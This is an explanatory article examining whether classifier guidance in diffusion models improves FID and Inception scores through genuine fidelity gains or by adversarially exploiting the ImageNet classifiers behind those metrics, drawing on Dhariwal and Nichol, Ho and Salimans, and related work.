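# Does guidance improve FID and Inception score by exploiting the classifiers behind those metrics?

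## How guided diffusion, the Inception score and FID work

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) used an image classifier to guide those steps, and the images scored much better on two standard measures, the Inception score and the Fréchet Inception distance (FID). Both measures are also computed with an image classifier, so the gain could come from better pictures or from changes that affect a classifier's output but not how the images look to people.

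On ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled with 1,000 object classes, guidance lowered a 256 × 256 pixel diffusion model's FID from 10.94 to 4.59 (lower is better) and raised its Inception score from 101 to 187 (higher is better). In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) asked whether the method improves classifier-based scores "simply because it is adversarial against such classifiers".

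### Sampling by repeated denoising

To train a diffusion model, one mixes a random amount of Gaussian noise into a photograph and has a neural network predict the noise, with squared error as the loss. A network that predicts the noise well at every noise level can also run the process in reverse, starting from pure noise. At each step, the network's prediction gives the mean μ and covariance Σ of a Gaussian for a slightly cleaner image. The sampler draws an image from this Gaussian and uses it as the input to the next step. Dhariwal and Nichol mostly used 250 steps on ImageNet. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes how coarse structure appears first and detail later.

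The same network can also be described as estimating a gradient called the *score*, and guidance depends on this description. The score is ∇log p(x), where p(x) is the probability density of noisy images at a given noise level, and it is unrelated to the Inception score. It points in the direction in which a small change to the noisy image raises its probability density fastest. For a standard bell curve, the score at x is −x, so at 2 it is −2, which points back towards the centre. Dividing the predicted noise by the noise's standard deviation and flipping its sign gives an estimate of the score. Each denoising step therefore moves the image towards more probable images and adds some fresh randomness.

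### Classifier guidance

Suppose the user wants a corgi. The sampler then needs the score of the density of corgi images, ∇log p(x|c), where c is the wanted class. Bayes' rule splits it in two:

∇log p(x|c) = ∇log p(x) + ∇log p(c|x)

An ordinary diffusion model supplies the first term on the right. The second is the gradient of a classifier's log probability for the class, taken with respect to the pixels. Classifier guidance adds that term to the sampling steps, usually with a multiplier:

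1. Train a classifier on noisy images. A clean-image classifier will not do, because most of the pictures it would meet during sampling are half noise. *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) gives the usual recipe: the classifier takes both the image and the noise level as inputs, and its training loss is the cross-entropy (the negative log probability of the true label) averaged over noise levels.
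2. At each denoising step, get μ and Σ from the diffusion model.
3. Compute g = ∇log p(c|x), the direction in pixel space that most quickly raises the classifier's log probability for c. In practice, as *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (2025) spells out, this is the gradient of the log-softmax of the classifier's raw output for that class.
4. Draw the next image from a Gaussian with mean μ + wΣg and the same covariance Σ.

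The shift comes from approximating the distribution the sampler should draw from, which is the product of the diffusion model's Gaussian and the classifier's probability p(c|x). If the steps are small, log p(c|x) is close to linear across the width of the Gaussian, with slope g. Adding a linear function to the logarithm of a Gaussian gives another Gaussian of the same shape, with its centre moved by Σg. Guidance then multiplies this shift by w.

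That multiplier is the guidance strength, which papers define in different ways. Here w is the factor on the guidance term, so w = 0 means no guidance; Dhariwal and Nichol call the same number s. The effect of a given w depends on the diffusion model. If the model isn't conditioned on class and the classifier is exact, w = 1 only produces a correct class-conditional model, and the class gets extra weight only when w > 1, as *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) points out. If the model already takes the class label as an input, any w > 0 gives the class extra weight. In theory, guiding a conditional model with strength w is equivalent to guiding an unconditional one with strength w + 1, but Ho and Salimans note that Dhariwal and Nichol got their best results by guiding a conditional model.

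For a conditional model, the density that guidance aims at is proportional to

p(x|c) p(c|x)ʷ

If two images are equally probable as pictures of a corgi, but the classifier gives one a probability of 0.9 for "corgi" and the other 0.45, guidance at w = 1 makes the first twice as likely as the second. At w = 4 the first is 16 times as likely, and at w = 10, which Dhariwal and Nichol also tried, it is 1,024 times as likely. As w increases, pictures of dogs that are half hidden or seen from odd angles quickly become rare in the sample.

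The sampler does not hit this target exactly. The target raises the classifier's probability to a power on clean images, before noise is added. Guidance raises it after noise is added, separately at every noise level, which gives a different density. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) derives both versions. The clean-image version averages p(c|x)ʷ over the clean images that could lie behind a noisy one, while guidance averages p(c|x) and then takes the power. For example, suppose w = 2 and a noisy image is equally likely to have come from an image that is certainly a corgi (probability 1) or one that certainly isn't (probability 0). The clean-image version gives the noisy image a weight of 0.5, and guidance gives it 0.25. *What does guidance do?* (2024) reports the same mismatch from earlier theoretical work, some of which found numerically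 that the two distributions can end up very different. The formula is still a good guide to the direction in which w pushes the samples, but a poor one to exactly where they land.

A classifier can be accurate and still have a poor gradient. Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, prove this by adding a fine, high-frequency ripple to the true class probabilities. A ripple with a height of 0.001 and a frequency of 10,000 changes no probability by more than 0.001, so the classification loss hardly moves, but it can change the slope by 10. In their sequence of such classifiers, the loss goes to zero while the error of the guidance term grows without limit. They also prove that if the classifier is about as smooth as the true probabilities, a small loss does imply a small gradient error, of order dε (up to logarithmic factors) for a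 loss gap of ε² in d dimensions. For an image, d is in the hundreds of thousands, so the bound is loose and does not rule out a classifier that labels images accurately but guides generation poorly.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered so that a classifier changes its answer although a person sees no matching change in content. The standard way to make one uses the same kind of gradient as guidance. Start from a finished photograph x, choose a wrong class c, and repeat

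x ← x + η ∇log p(c|x)

with a small step size η, while keeping the total change to each pixel below what people notice. Many versions use only the sign of each component of the gradient, so that every pixel value moves by the same small amount.

Tiny changes to an image can greatly change a classifier's output because images have so many pixel values. A 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608 of them. Suppose, for illustration, that brightness runs from 0 to 1 and that the log probability of the wrong class changes by an average of 0.01 per unit change in a single value. Nobody would see a change of one grey level out of 255 in every value. If each value moves in the direction that raises the log probability, the total increase is about 7.7 on a straight-line estimate. That multiplies the probability by more than 2,000, enough to take a class from one in 5,000 to over 40 per cent.

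Guidance clearly resembles this kind of attack, and Ho and Salimans say that one can interpret classifier-guided sampling as a gradient-based attack on an image classifier. One textbook, *Generative Models* (2026), calls the classifier term in the guided score the "adversarial gradient". That name doesn't show that guidance exploits the classifier, and the same textbook says that guidance improves visual fidelity. The two methods also differ. The attack starts from a finished photograph and follows only the classifier's gradient, but guidance starts from noise and uses a classifier trained on noisy images. At every step, it adds the classifier's gradient to the diffusion model's own update towards plausible pictures.

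### The Inception score

Both scores predate image guidance. Researchers devised them for generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older family of generators in which one network makes images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. (The word "adversarial" there refers to that contest and not to adversarial examples.) Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, wanted an automatic substitute for human annotators, whose verdicts shifted with the set-up of the task and with their motivation. They ran every generated image through Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and kept its class probabilities p(y|x). They had two requirements: a picture of a recognisable object should get a confident prediction, and the predictions should vary from picture to picture. The Inception score (IS) combines the two:

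IS = exp( E KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) )

Here p(y) is the average prediction over all generated images, E is the average over those images, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a single image, the divergence is the sum over classes of p(y|x) log( p(y|x) / p(y) ).

In a two-class example, half the images are cats and half are dogs, and the classifier gives each image's correct class a probability of 0.9. The average prediction is 0.5 for each class, so every image contributes 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37, and the Inception score is exp(0.37), about 1.45. If confidence drops to 0.6, the score is about 1.02, barely above the minimum of 1. Full confidence gives 2, the maximum for two classes. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the maximum is 1,000. If the generator makes only cats, still classified with 0.9 confidence,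 each prediction equals the average prediction, so every divergence is zero and the score is 1 however good the cats are.

Salimans and colleagues found modest evidence for the Inception score. Annotators could tell real CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 × 32 pixels, from the GAN's 78.7 per cent of the time. That fell to 71.4 per cent when the GAN's images were limited to the 1 per cent with the highest Inception scores. They advised using about 50,000 images because the score partly measures variety. They also gave a warning that bears directly on guidance, which is that the score suits models trained by some independent criterion and that "directly optimizing Inception score will lead to the generation of adversarial examples".

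The Inception score does not use real images. As Dhariwal and Nichol point out, it also does not reward variety within a class, so a model that has memorised a small part of the data can still score high. A generator that always produced the same flawless photograph for each class would reach the maximum.

Given how guidance and IS are defined, guidance should raise IS somewhat. Guidance favours images with a high p(c|x), and IS goes up when p(y|x) is confident, so IS will rise as long as the steering classifier and Inception broadly agree on which images are easy to classify. Ho and Salimans say that IS favours easily classified data by design. A rise in IS alone is therefore weak evidence that guidance improved the images rather than fooled the classifiers.

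### The Fréchet Inception distance

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, wanted a measure that brings in the real images. They kept the Inception network (the version called Inception-v3) but ignored its class probabilities and read out its last pooling layer, which summarises each image in 2,048 numbers, or features. They passed the whole training set through the network and computed the mean m and covariance C of the features. Then they did the same with 50,000 generated images, which gives m′ and C′. FID is the squared distance between the two Gaussians that have those means and covariances:

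FID = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr( C + C′ − 2√(CC′) )

Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the root is a matrix square root. The first term measures how far apart the two averages are, and the second measures how much the spreads differ.

With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the real feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated one has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.8, then FID is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. Matching the two distributions percentile by percentile, squaring each gap and averaging gives the same number. This is the one-dimensional case of the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, works through that connection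 and describes FID as a Gaussian proxy for such a distance that takes little compute.

Because FID adds the error in the mean to the error in the spread, an improvement in one can outweigh a worsening in the other. Suppose an unguided generator has the right spread but its mean is off by 0.3, which gives an FID of 0.3² = 0.09. Guidance reduces the error in the mean to 0.1 but makes the standard deviation 0.1 too small. FID drops to 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, although the images have become less varied.

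Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging photographs of celebrity faces with noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls or black-and-white speckle, and by mixing in ImageNet pictures. In all six tests, FID rose steadily with the damage, while IS fluctuated, stayed flat or, in the worst case, improved. This is good evidence that FID detects gross damage to a set of images, but none of the tests included images made by following a classifier's gradient.

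The formula compares only means and covariances, where Heusel and colleagues stopped "for practical reasons". Two sets of features can agree on both and still have quite different shapes. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) gives the example of a standard Gaussian and a uniform distribution over a box running from −√3 to √3 in each direction. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so the distance between them is zero. Researchers now often compute the same Fréchet distance on features from other networks, which changes which features count but doesn't fix this problem with the formula. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) names two such networks, DINOv2 and CLIP, which learned to match images with captions.

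FID is still the de facto standard, according to *MIND* (2026), which proposes a replacement. *MIND* also explains why people generally compute FID from 10,000 or 50,000 images. The covariance matrix of the 2,048 features has over four million entries, and it is not of full rank with 2,048 images or fewer. Even with the larger samples the estimate is biased, and Wu notes that the bias can differ between models and so reverse a close ranking. The choice of reference set also affects FID. Some papers have compared against arbitrary subsets of the training data, so Dhariwal and Nichol recomputed competing models' scores against the full set wherever they could. For these reasons, small differences in FID between papers deserve little weight.

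### Precision and recall

Neither score shows whether a change came from better individual images or from a different range of images, so Dhariwal and Nichol also report precision and recall. Precision is the fraction of generated images that fall inside the region that real images occupy in a network's feature space. It measures fidelity, or how convincing each image is. Recall is the fraction of real images that fall inside the region that generated images occupy. It measures diversity, or how much of the real variety the generated set covers. A generator that makes one convincing corgi portrait over and over would have high precision and very low recall. These measures separate fidelity from diversity, but they still depend on a network's features, so they don't settle whether guidance exploits such features.

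### Two different networks

The classifier that guides sampling and the classifier used to compute FID and the Inception score are different networks trained on the same ImageNet labels.

| | Guiding classifier | Metric network |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Half of a U-Net, the design that the diffusion model itself uses | Inception-v3 |
| Input | Noisy images, with their noise level | Finished images |
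| Training labels | ImageNet classes | ImageNet classes |
| Output in use | Gradient of the log probability of the wanted class | Class probabilities for IS; 2,048 pooled features for FID |
| When it runs | At every guided sampling step | After sampling ends |

Dhariwal and Nichol trained their guiding classifier on images with the same noise as the diffusion model's and added random crops to reduce overfitting. Their sampling uses no gradients from Inception-v3. If guidance produced patterns that fooled only the guiding classifier, there would be no reason for IS and FID to improve. The adversarial explanation therefore requires that the patterns also affect Inception-v3, which has a different architecture and was trained on clean images.

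That possibility remains because both networks learned to separate the same 1,000 classes. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) stresses that the features FID uses are only one linear layer before Inception's class outputs. Changing an image to raise one network's probability for "corgi" could well raise the other's, whether or not the image shows a better dog.

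## The case that guidance fools the metric networks

Ho and Salimans raised this suspicion only as a question, and gave it as one reason for wanting a guidance method without a classifier. They also asked whether guided diffusion models score well because they are starting to resemble GANs, which already did well on FID and the Inception score. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) stated the first suspicion more directly in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*. They wrote that repeatedly following a classifier's gradient is "akin to a black-box adversarial attack on the Inception classifier" and may improve FID without improving how the images look. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the target network, so they work out the changes on a substitute. Here the guiding classifier would be the substitute and Inception-v3 the target.

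### The argument, step by step

1. Each guided step has the form of a targeted attack. It moves the image along ∇log p(c|x), the gradient that an attacker would follow to make a classifier answer c. This holds by definition.
2. That gradient can favour changes that raise the classifier's probability for c without making the image look more like c. Experiments establish this for ordinary classifiers trained on clean images. For guiding classifiers, which train on noisy images, the evidence is mixed.
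3. Attacks transfer: an image altered to mislead one network often misleads another network trained on the same data. This is well established for small changes to finished photographs, though success rates vary widely.
4. FID and the Inception score both depend on a network trained on the same data as the guiding classifier. This is a fact about the metrics.
5. The patterns that guidance adds survive the remaining denoising steps and shift Inception-v3's outputs in a direction that improves the scores. This is conjecture.
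6. Therefore both scores can rise although the pictures look no better.

If every premise holds, guidance can improve scores by exploiting the classifiers behind the metrics. But this effect explains the gain that Dhariwal and Nichol reported only if it is large enough to account for much of the fall in FID.

### The guiding classifier's gradient

Sahu and colleagues showed with their rippled classifiers that a low loss does not guarantee a good gradient. Earlier work had proved that one can change a classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy, and Kawar and colleagues extend that proof to classifiers trained on noisy images.

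In *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) show that guidance can fool a classifier in an actual sampler. They guided an ImageNet diffusion model with a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, trained only on clean images. At each step they gave it the diffusion model's current estimate of the finished picture. With "indigo bird" as the target class, some runs failed to produce the bird even though the classifier's loss fell to a low level. The adversarial explanation proposes the same kind of failure, but in the networks behind the metrics rather than in the guiding classifier.

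Dhariwal and Nichol trained their guiding classifier on noisy images, however, and Shen and colleagues argue that this makes adversarial gradients less likely. Averaging a loss over random noise smooths it. If the loss never exceeds C and the noise has standard deviation σ, the averaged loss changes by at most about 0.8 C/σ per unit of distance in pixel space. To compare the noise-trained classifier with an ordinary ResNet-50, Shen and colleagues started from random backgrounds and followed each classifier's gradient for 1,000 steps, without a diffusion model. The noise-trained classifier produced recognisable traces of a cock and a goldfinch, while the ResNet-50 produced nothing recognisable.

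Kawar and colleagues ran a similar test, with less reassuring results. They started from existing images, set the noise level to zero and followed the gradient of a classifier trained on noisy images towards other classes. The resulting images contained more adversarial noise and looked less like the target class than those made with a classifier also trained on adversarial examples.

The two tests are compatible, because Shen and colleagues gave their classifier a noise level that fell from high to low, while Kawar and colleagues used only a noise level of zero. The smoothing bound is 0.8 C when σ is 1 but 80 C when σ is 0.01, so it offers almost no protection once the image is nearly clean. If guidance adds adversarial patterns, it most likely does so in the last denoising steps. Guidance also moves the image least in those steps, because its shift is proportional to the covariance Σ, which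 shrinks as the noise does. This limits the damage but doesn't rule it out, because an adversarial change can be very small.

### Transfer to Inception-v3

Adversarial examples made on one network often cause errors in another, but it is harder to make the second network give a particular wrong answer. In 2016, *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* reported that a different model rarely assigned the label the attacker wanted. Guidance has a target class, so this harder kind of transfer is the relevant one.

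Later attacks did much better. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, gave each a random wrong target class, and used the gradients of a ResNet-50 to alter it towards that class, changing no pixel value by more than 16 out of 255. They then passed the altered images to other networks, including Inception-v3. The table gives the percentage that Inception-v3 assigned to the target class, which would be close to zero for unaltered photographs.

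| Source network | Attack raises the log probability | Attack raises the raw class output |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 10.6 | 43.6 |
| Slightly robust ResNet-50 | 50.8 | 73.1 |
| More robust ResNet-50 | 58.2 | 55.0 |

The robust versions were trained on adversarial examples, with perturbations ten times as large for the last row as for the middle one. Guidance follows the log probability, so the first column of figures is the closer comparison. The attack also ran for 300 steps and used momentum, random distortions of the image and a blurred gradient, which help the attack transfer but aren't part of standard classifier guidance.

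The jump from 10.6 to 50.8 per cent is the best evidence for the adversarial explanation, because a guiding classifier may itself be slightly robust. Guidance needs a classifier trained on noisy images, and Vaeth and colleagues (2024) note in *GradCheck* that such training can be interpreted as a special type of adversarial training. If so, it could make the guiding classifier an unusually good substitute for Inception-v3 when crafting attacks on it. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), which trained 36 architectures on adversarial examples, also found that attacks from such models transfer significantly better than attacks from ordinary ones.

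One difficulty with this is that transfer depends on how robust each network is. Springer and colleagues found that success falls again when the source becomes very robust, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that simple attacks transfer well among robust classifiers but only weakly outside that group. FID and the Inception score use Inception-v3, an ordinary classifier outside that group. None of these studies used a noise-trained guiding classifier as the source, so its transfer rate can't be inferred from their results.

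The other, more basic difficulty is that robust classifiers tend to have gradients that people can interpret. Following these gradients adds visible features of the class, as in the cock and goldfinch test. The robustness that would help guidance influence Inception-v3 would therefore also make its changes visible, and guidance that gives a bird clearer feathers does more than fool a classifier.

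The transfer figures may understate the risk in one respect, because an attacker has to overturn a correct answer, whereas guidance only has to strengthen one. An attack that raises a class's probability from one in 5,000 to 40 per cent multiplies its odds by more than 3,000. If Inception-v3 already gives a generated corgi a probability of 0.6, raising it to 0.9 multiplies the odds by only six. A weak transferred pattern could do that, which would raise the Inception score.

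FID is harder to improve by this route because it depends on the 2,048 features rather than the class probabilities. In a second experiment, Springer and colleagues altered photographs so that their features in a ResNet-50 matched those of an unrelated picture, then checked whether the features also matched in other networks. For Inception-v3, the average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of features point the same way, was 0.58 when the ResNet-50 was an ordinary one and 0.67 when it was slightly robust. Inception's pooled features are never negative, so even unrelated pictures have a positive similarity, and the difference between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone. They conclude that features transfer poorly from ordinary networks to most others, even when the class label transfers.

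To lower FID, changes to the features must also bring the mean and covariance of the whole set closer to those of real photographs. An arbitrary disturbance would be more likely to push them away. The adversarial explanation could still hold if unguided images fall short of real ones in the features that signal a class. The class outputs are a single linear layer above the features FID uses, so a transferred push towards the class would then narrow the gap. No transfer experiment described here tested this possibility.

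The diffusion model itself is another obstacle to fooling the metric networks. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review that also makes its attacks on a ResNet-50 and tests them on Inception-v3, evaluates DiffPure as a defence. DiffPure adds noise to a suspect image and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, which tends to erase adversarial patterns too. Guided sampling does something similar to its own output, because a pattern added early has to pass through every later denoising step. Patterns added in the final steps get little of this cleaning, which is another reason to suspect those steps most.

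### Early warnings about the scores

Salimans and colleagues had warned in 2016 that optimising the Inception score directly would produce adversarial examples. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, showed how far this could go. They took an image, chose a class j, and repeated

x ← x + 0.001 · sign( ∇p(j|x) )

for 100 steps, using Inception's own gradient, so that no pixel value moved by more than 0.1. By cycling through all 1,000 classes they also made the average prediction nearly uniform, which the score rewards. Starting from random pixels, they reached an Inception score of 986, where the maximum is 1,000. Starting from the output of a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, they reached about 900, and the pictures looked no more natural than before. Published scores at the time were around 10.

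This proves that a nearly perfect Inception score is compatible with meaningless images. It does not prove that guidance exploits the weakness, since Barratt and Sharma used the gradient of the metric network and guidance uses a different network's. (Researchers have also optimised images and generators directly for FID.)

Barratt and Sharma also worried that researchers who use the Inception score to choose between models, or to decide when to stop training, are optimising it indirectly and will drift towards adversarial examples. Choosing the guidance strength by FID is a mild case of this. But because the search adjusts only one number, it can't design a pattern of pixels and can only set how much of the guiding classifier's gradient to use. The danger therefore depends on what that gradient already contains.

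Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) set a closer precedent for guidance in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. Their only generative model was a simple Gaussian for each class. They drew a blurry starting image from it, then followed the gradient of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 towards that class for 60 steps. Like guidance, their method used one ImageNet classifier to make the images and another to score them.

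| ImageNet images | Inception score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Santurkar and colleagues, 224 × 224 | 259.0 | 36.0 |
| BigGAN, 256 × 256 | 233.1 | 7.4 |
| Real training images | 331.9 | – |

BigGAN was the leading GAN of the day. The resolutions differ, which matters for the Inception score, since BigGAN scored only 166.5 at 128 × 128. Before Ho and Salimans raised their question, Santurkar and colleagues had explained their own high score by saying that their samples were "essentially adversarial examples". Such examples transfer between models, so they probably draw the confident predictions that the Inception score rewards.

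This result supports the adversarial explanation much more strongly for the Inception score than for FID. Gradient ascent on a classifier beat the best GAN on Inception score, but its FID was almost five times worse, while Dhariwal and Nichol's guidance improved both. Even the high Inception score was not purely a result of fooling the metric, because the gradient-ascent images visibly contained their target classes and the researchers who generated them considered them realistic. Extending the adversarial explanation to FID requires an account of how a classifier's gradient brings a diffusion model's images closer to the real distribution, even though gradient ascent alone left images far from it.

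### The resemblance to GANs

Ho and Salimans's other question concerns how GANs learn. Training changes the weights of a GAN's generator so that its images move along the gradient of a second network, the discriminator. The pixels can also be moved directly, without a generator. In *Unifying GANs and Score-Based Diffusion as Generative Particle Models*, Franceschi, Gartrell and colleagues (2023) describe both GANs and diffusion models as pushing a cloud of images through pixel space, and they train a GAN with no generator as a proof of concept. Classifier guidance also moves pixels along a network's gradient, which is the resemblance Ho and Salimans had in mind when they mentioned GANs with "nonparametric" generators.

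Classifier guidance only partly resembles GAN training. A GAN's discriminator learns to separate real images from generated ones and keeps training as the generated ones improve, whereas the guiding classifier learns to tell classes apart, such as corgis and beagles, never trains on generated images, and stays fixed during sampling. Santurkar and colleagues thought GANs had a better FID than the images they generated themselves because GANs train against a discriminator, which guidance doesn't do. Even a closer resemblance wouldn't show that guidance improves the metrics without improving the images, because GANs may score well partly by making good pictures.

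### Guided diffusion as a deliberate attack

Researchers have since used guided diffusion to fool classifiers deliberately. In *AdvDiff*, Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023) added a target classifier's gradient to diffusion sampling to produce realistic images that the classifier misclassifies. In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) made images that several classifiers misclassify, including Inception-v3 when it wasn't used to make them. Content that misleads one classifier can therefore survive diffusion sampling and also mislead a classifier with the metric network's architecture.

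These attacks steer towards a class that the picture should not show, so that classifiers mistake one thing for another. Collins and colleagues also take extra steps to make their attacks transfer to other networks, and some of their images contain visible elements of the wrong class, so hidden patterns don't fully explain why those networks err. In ordinary guidance, by contrast, the diffusion model and the guiding classifier both steer towards the intended class, such as "corgi", and making the corgi clearer is one way to raise the classifier's probability. The attacks show that sampling can raise this probability adversarially, but not that it does so when a clearer picture would also raise it.

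## The case that guidance trades diversity for real fidelity

Dhariwal and Nichol designed classifier guidance to make clearer images and expected it to reduce diversity. They suggested that diffusion models still trailed GANs because researchers had refined GAN architectures more thoroughly and because GANs could trade diversity for fidelity. They introduced guidance so that diffusion models could make the same trade.

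Their explanation is that increasing the exponent w in p(c|x)ʷ sharpens the classifier's probabilities, so the sample contains more clear images of the class and fewer ambiguous ones. If this is all that guidance does, the scores improve because the sample contains more good pictures, and recall falls because it covers less of the class.

### Truncation in GANs

A GAN's generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. In training, each number typically comes from a standard normal distribution. Truncation, introduced with BigGAN, draws the numbers at sampling time from a normal distribution with its tails cut off, so none is far from zero. Extreme values are rare in training, and leaving them out tends to give more typical, better-formed images. Tightening the limit raises fidelity and lowers diversity.

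Dhariwal and Nichol compared guidance with truncation on 128 × 128 ImageNet images. They ran BigGAN-deep, a deeper version of BigGAN, at ten truncation limits from 0.1 to 1.0. Changing the limit to raise BigGAN-deep's Inception score worsened its FID. Guided diffusion gave a better tradeoff between the two scores throughout. It gave a better tradeoff between precision and recall only up to a certain precision, which it could not exceed.

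Truncation changes which random numbers enter the generator and doesn't follow any classifier's gradient. It can therefore raise Inception score by reducing diversity, without anything that resembles an attack. Guidance could plausibly raise the score the same way, but truncation doesn't establish this, because guidance does follow a classifier's gradient.

### The scores at different guidance strengths

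Dhariwal and Nichol report the following figures for their class-conditional model at 256 × 256 pixels. Spatial FID applies the FID formula to Inception features that encode where things are in the image.

| w | FID | Spatial FID | Inception score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.94 | 6.02 | 101 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 4.59 | 5.25 | 187 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 9.11 | 10.93 | 284 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

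At w = 1, precision is higher and recall lower than without guidance, as we would expect if guidance trades diversity for fidelity. At w = 10, the Inception score and precision are higher still, but recall has dropped to 0.32 and FID has doubled. The model's precision and recall are then close to BigGAN-deep's 0.87 and 0.28. In this respect, strong guidance makes a diffusion model resemble a GAN, as Ho and Salimans suspected.

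### Reweighting images without changing them

Average confidence can rise even if guidance doesn't change any individual image, only how often each kind appears. Suppose that half of a model's images of some class are clear, 30 per cent are cluttered and 20 per cent are odd, and that a classifier gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for the class. Reweighting multiplies each share by the probability to the power w, then rescales the shares to add up to 100 per cent. At w = 1 the products are 0.45, 0.18 and 0.06, which add up to 0.69, so the share of clear images rises to 0.45/0.69, or 65 per cent.

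| | Confidence | Share at w = 0 | Share at w = 1 | Share at w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.9 | 50% | 65% | 89% |
| Cluttered | 0.6 | 30% | 26% | 11% |
| Odd | 0.3 | 20% | 9% | 0.4% |
| Mean confidence | | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

In this example, each image keeps its original confidence, and only the proportions change. The sample looks better on average, but it now contains almost none of the odd images.

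The real sampler doesn't reweight exactly, but *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) proves a related result for it. If the model's scores are exact, guidance lowers the average of 1/p(c|x). This average gives most weight to the images with the lowest p(c|x), since a probability of 0.3 counts as 3.3 and one of 0.9 as 1.1. In the example, it falls from 1.72 to 1.45 at w = 1 and to 1.18 at w = 4. An earlier version, *Provable Efficiency of Guidance in Diffusion Models for General Data Distribution* (2025), notes that p(c|x) here is the true class probability, which avoids the problems that Barratt and Sharma found with a trained classifier. Guidance can therefore raise confidence even when it is not measured by a trained classifier.

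The theorem concerns averages, and individual images can get worse. Jiao and colleagues made 20,000 ImageNet images at each guidance strength and compared them with unguided images from the same starting noise. The average improved as guidance got stronger, but at every strength some images had a lower class probability than their unguided counterparts. Because they measured these probabilities with Inception-v3, the experiment can't show whether guidance was exploiting the metric network.

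However large w becomes, reweighting can't raise mean confidence above the level for the clearest images, which is 0.9 in the example. An adversarial pattern could raise it further. If Inception-v3 were more confident about guided images than about the clearest real photographs, reweighting could not be the whole explanation. The Inception scores show no sign of this. Even the score of 284 at w = 10 is below the 331.9 that Santurkar and colleagues list for real training images, although the two figures come from different evaluations.

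The reason FID falls is less obvious. If the unguided model reproduced each class perfectly, its FID would already be close to zero, and favouring clear images could only raise it. So the unguided model must be making too many unclear or malformed images. Suppose real photographs of the class split 65/26/9, but the model produces 50/30/20 because some of its pictures come out garbled. Reweighting at w = 1 then restores the real proportions, and w = 4 overshoots them. With confidence as the only feature, the FID formula gives 0.008 without guidance, 0 at w = 1 and 0.018 at w = 4. Dhariwal and Nichol's FID also falls and then rises as guidance increases.

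There is direct evidence that selection alone can lower FID. Dhariwal and Nichol cite work by Razavi and colleagues, who used a classifier to discard bad samples from another kind of image generator and found that its FID improved. Discarding images doesn't change the pixels of those that remain, but the classifier still determines which images are kept, and a metric network trained on the same labels may have similar biases.

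Dhariwal and Nichol tried to concentrate on probable images without a classifier by lowering the "temperature" of their 128 × 128 model. They did this either by shrinking the random noise added at each step or by scaling up the model's score. Neither method improved the metrics substantially. Low temperatures gave low precision and recall, and the images were blurry and smooth. The benefit of guidance therefore depends on what the classifier adds, not just on less randomness, as both the fidelity and adversarial explanations predict.

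### How much room is left for adversarial changes

Dhariwal and Nichol write that they can raise the guidance strength "by an order of magnitude without obtaining adversarial examples". They support this mainly with sample images. In one set, they keep the starting noise fixed and raise w from 0 to 5.5. Some images change drastically and others hardly at all. The drastic changes are visible, so they are not hidden patterns, but a faint pattern could still have raised a classifier's confidence in the images that hardly change.

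"Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis" reports no test with a held-out classifier or human raters. In its early experiments with unconditional models at w = 1, the guiding classifier gave the final images a probability of about 50 per cent for the wanted class, although they did not look like that class. Even if guidance produces no adversarial examples in the usual sense, a faint pattern that only makes a classifier more confident in a correct label would still inflate the Inception score.

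FID is best at moderate guidance strength, but part of the improvement could still be adversarial. As guidance gets stronger, a hidden push towards the class could first bring the images' features closer to those of real images and then overshoot, so FID would fall and then rise, just as it does under reweighting.

Precision and recall can't settle the matter either, because Dhariwal and Nichol's evaluation code computes both from Inception-v3's features, as it does FID. If guidance moved every image's features towards the typical values for its class, more of them would fall inside the region of real images, which would raise precision. The features would also be closer together, which would lower recall.

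However, some of the lost diversity is visible without any metric. Dhariwal and Nichol ran a deterministic sampler backwards from real photographs to noise, then forwards again. They recovered the photographs almost perfectly without guidance, but the results were only roughly similar with guidance at w = 2.5, which means the guided sampler had stopped reaching some real images.

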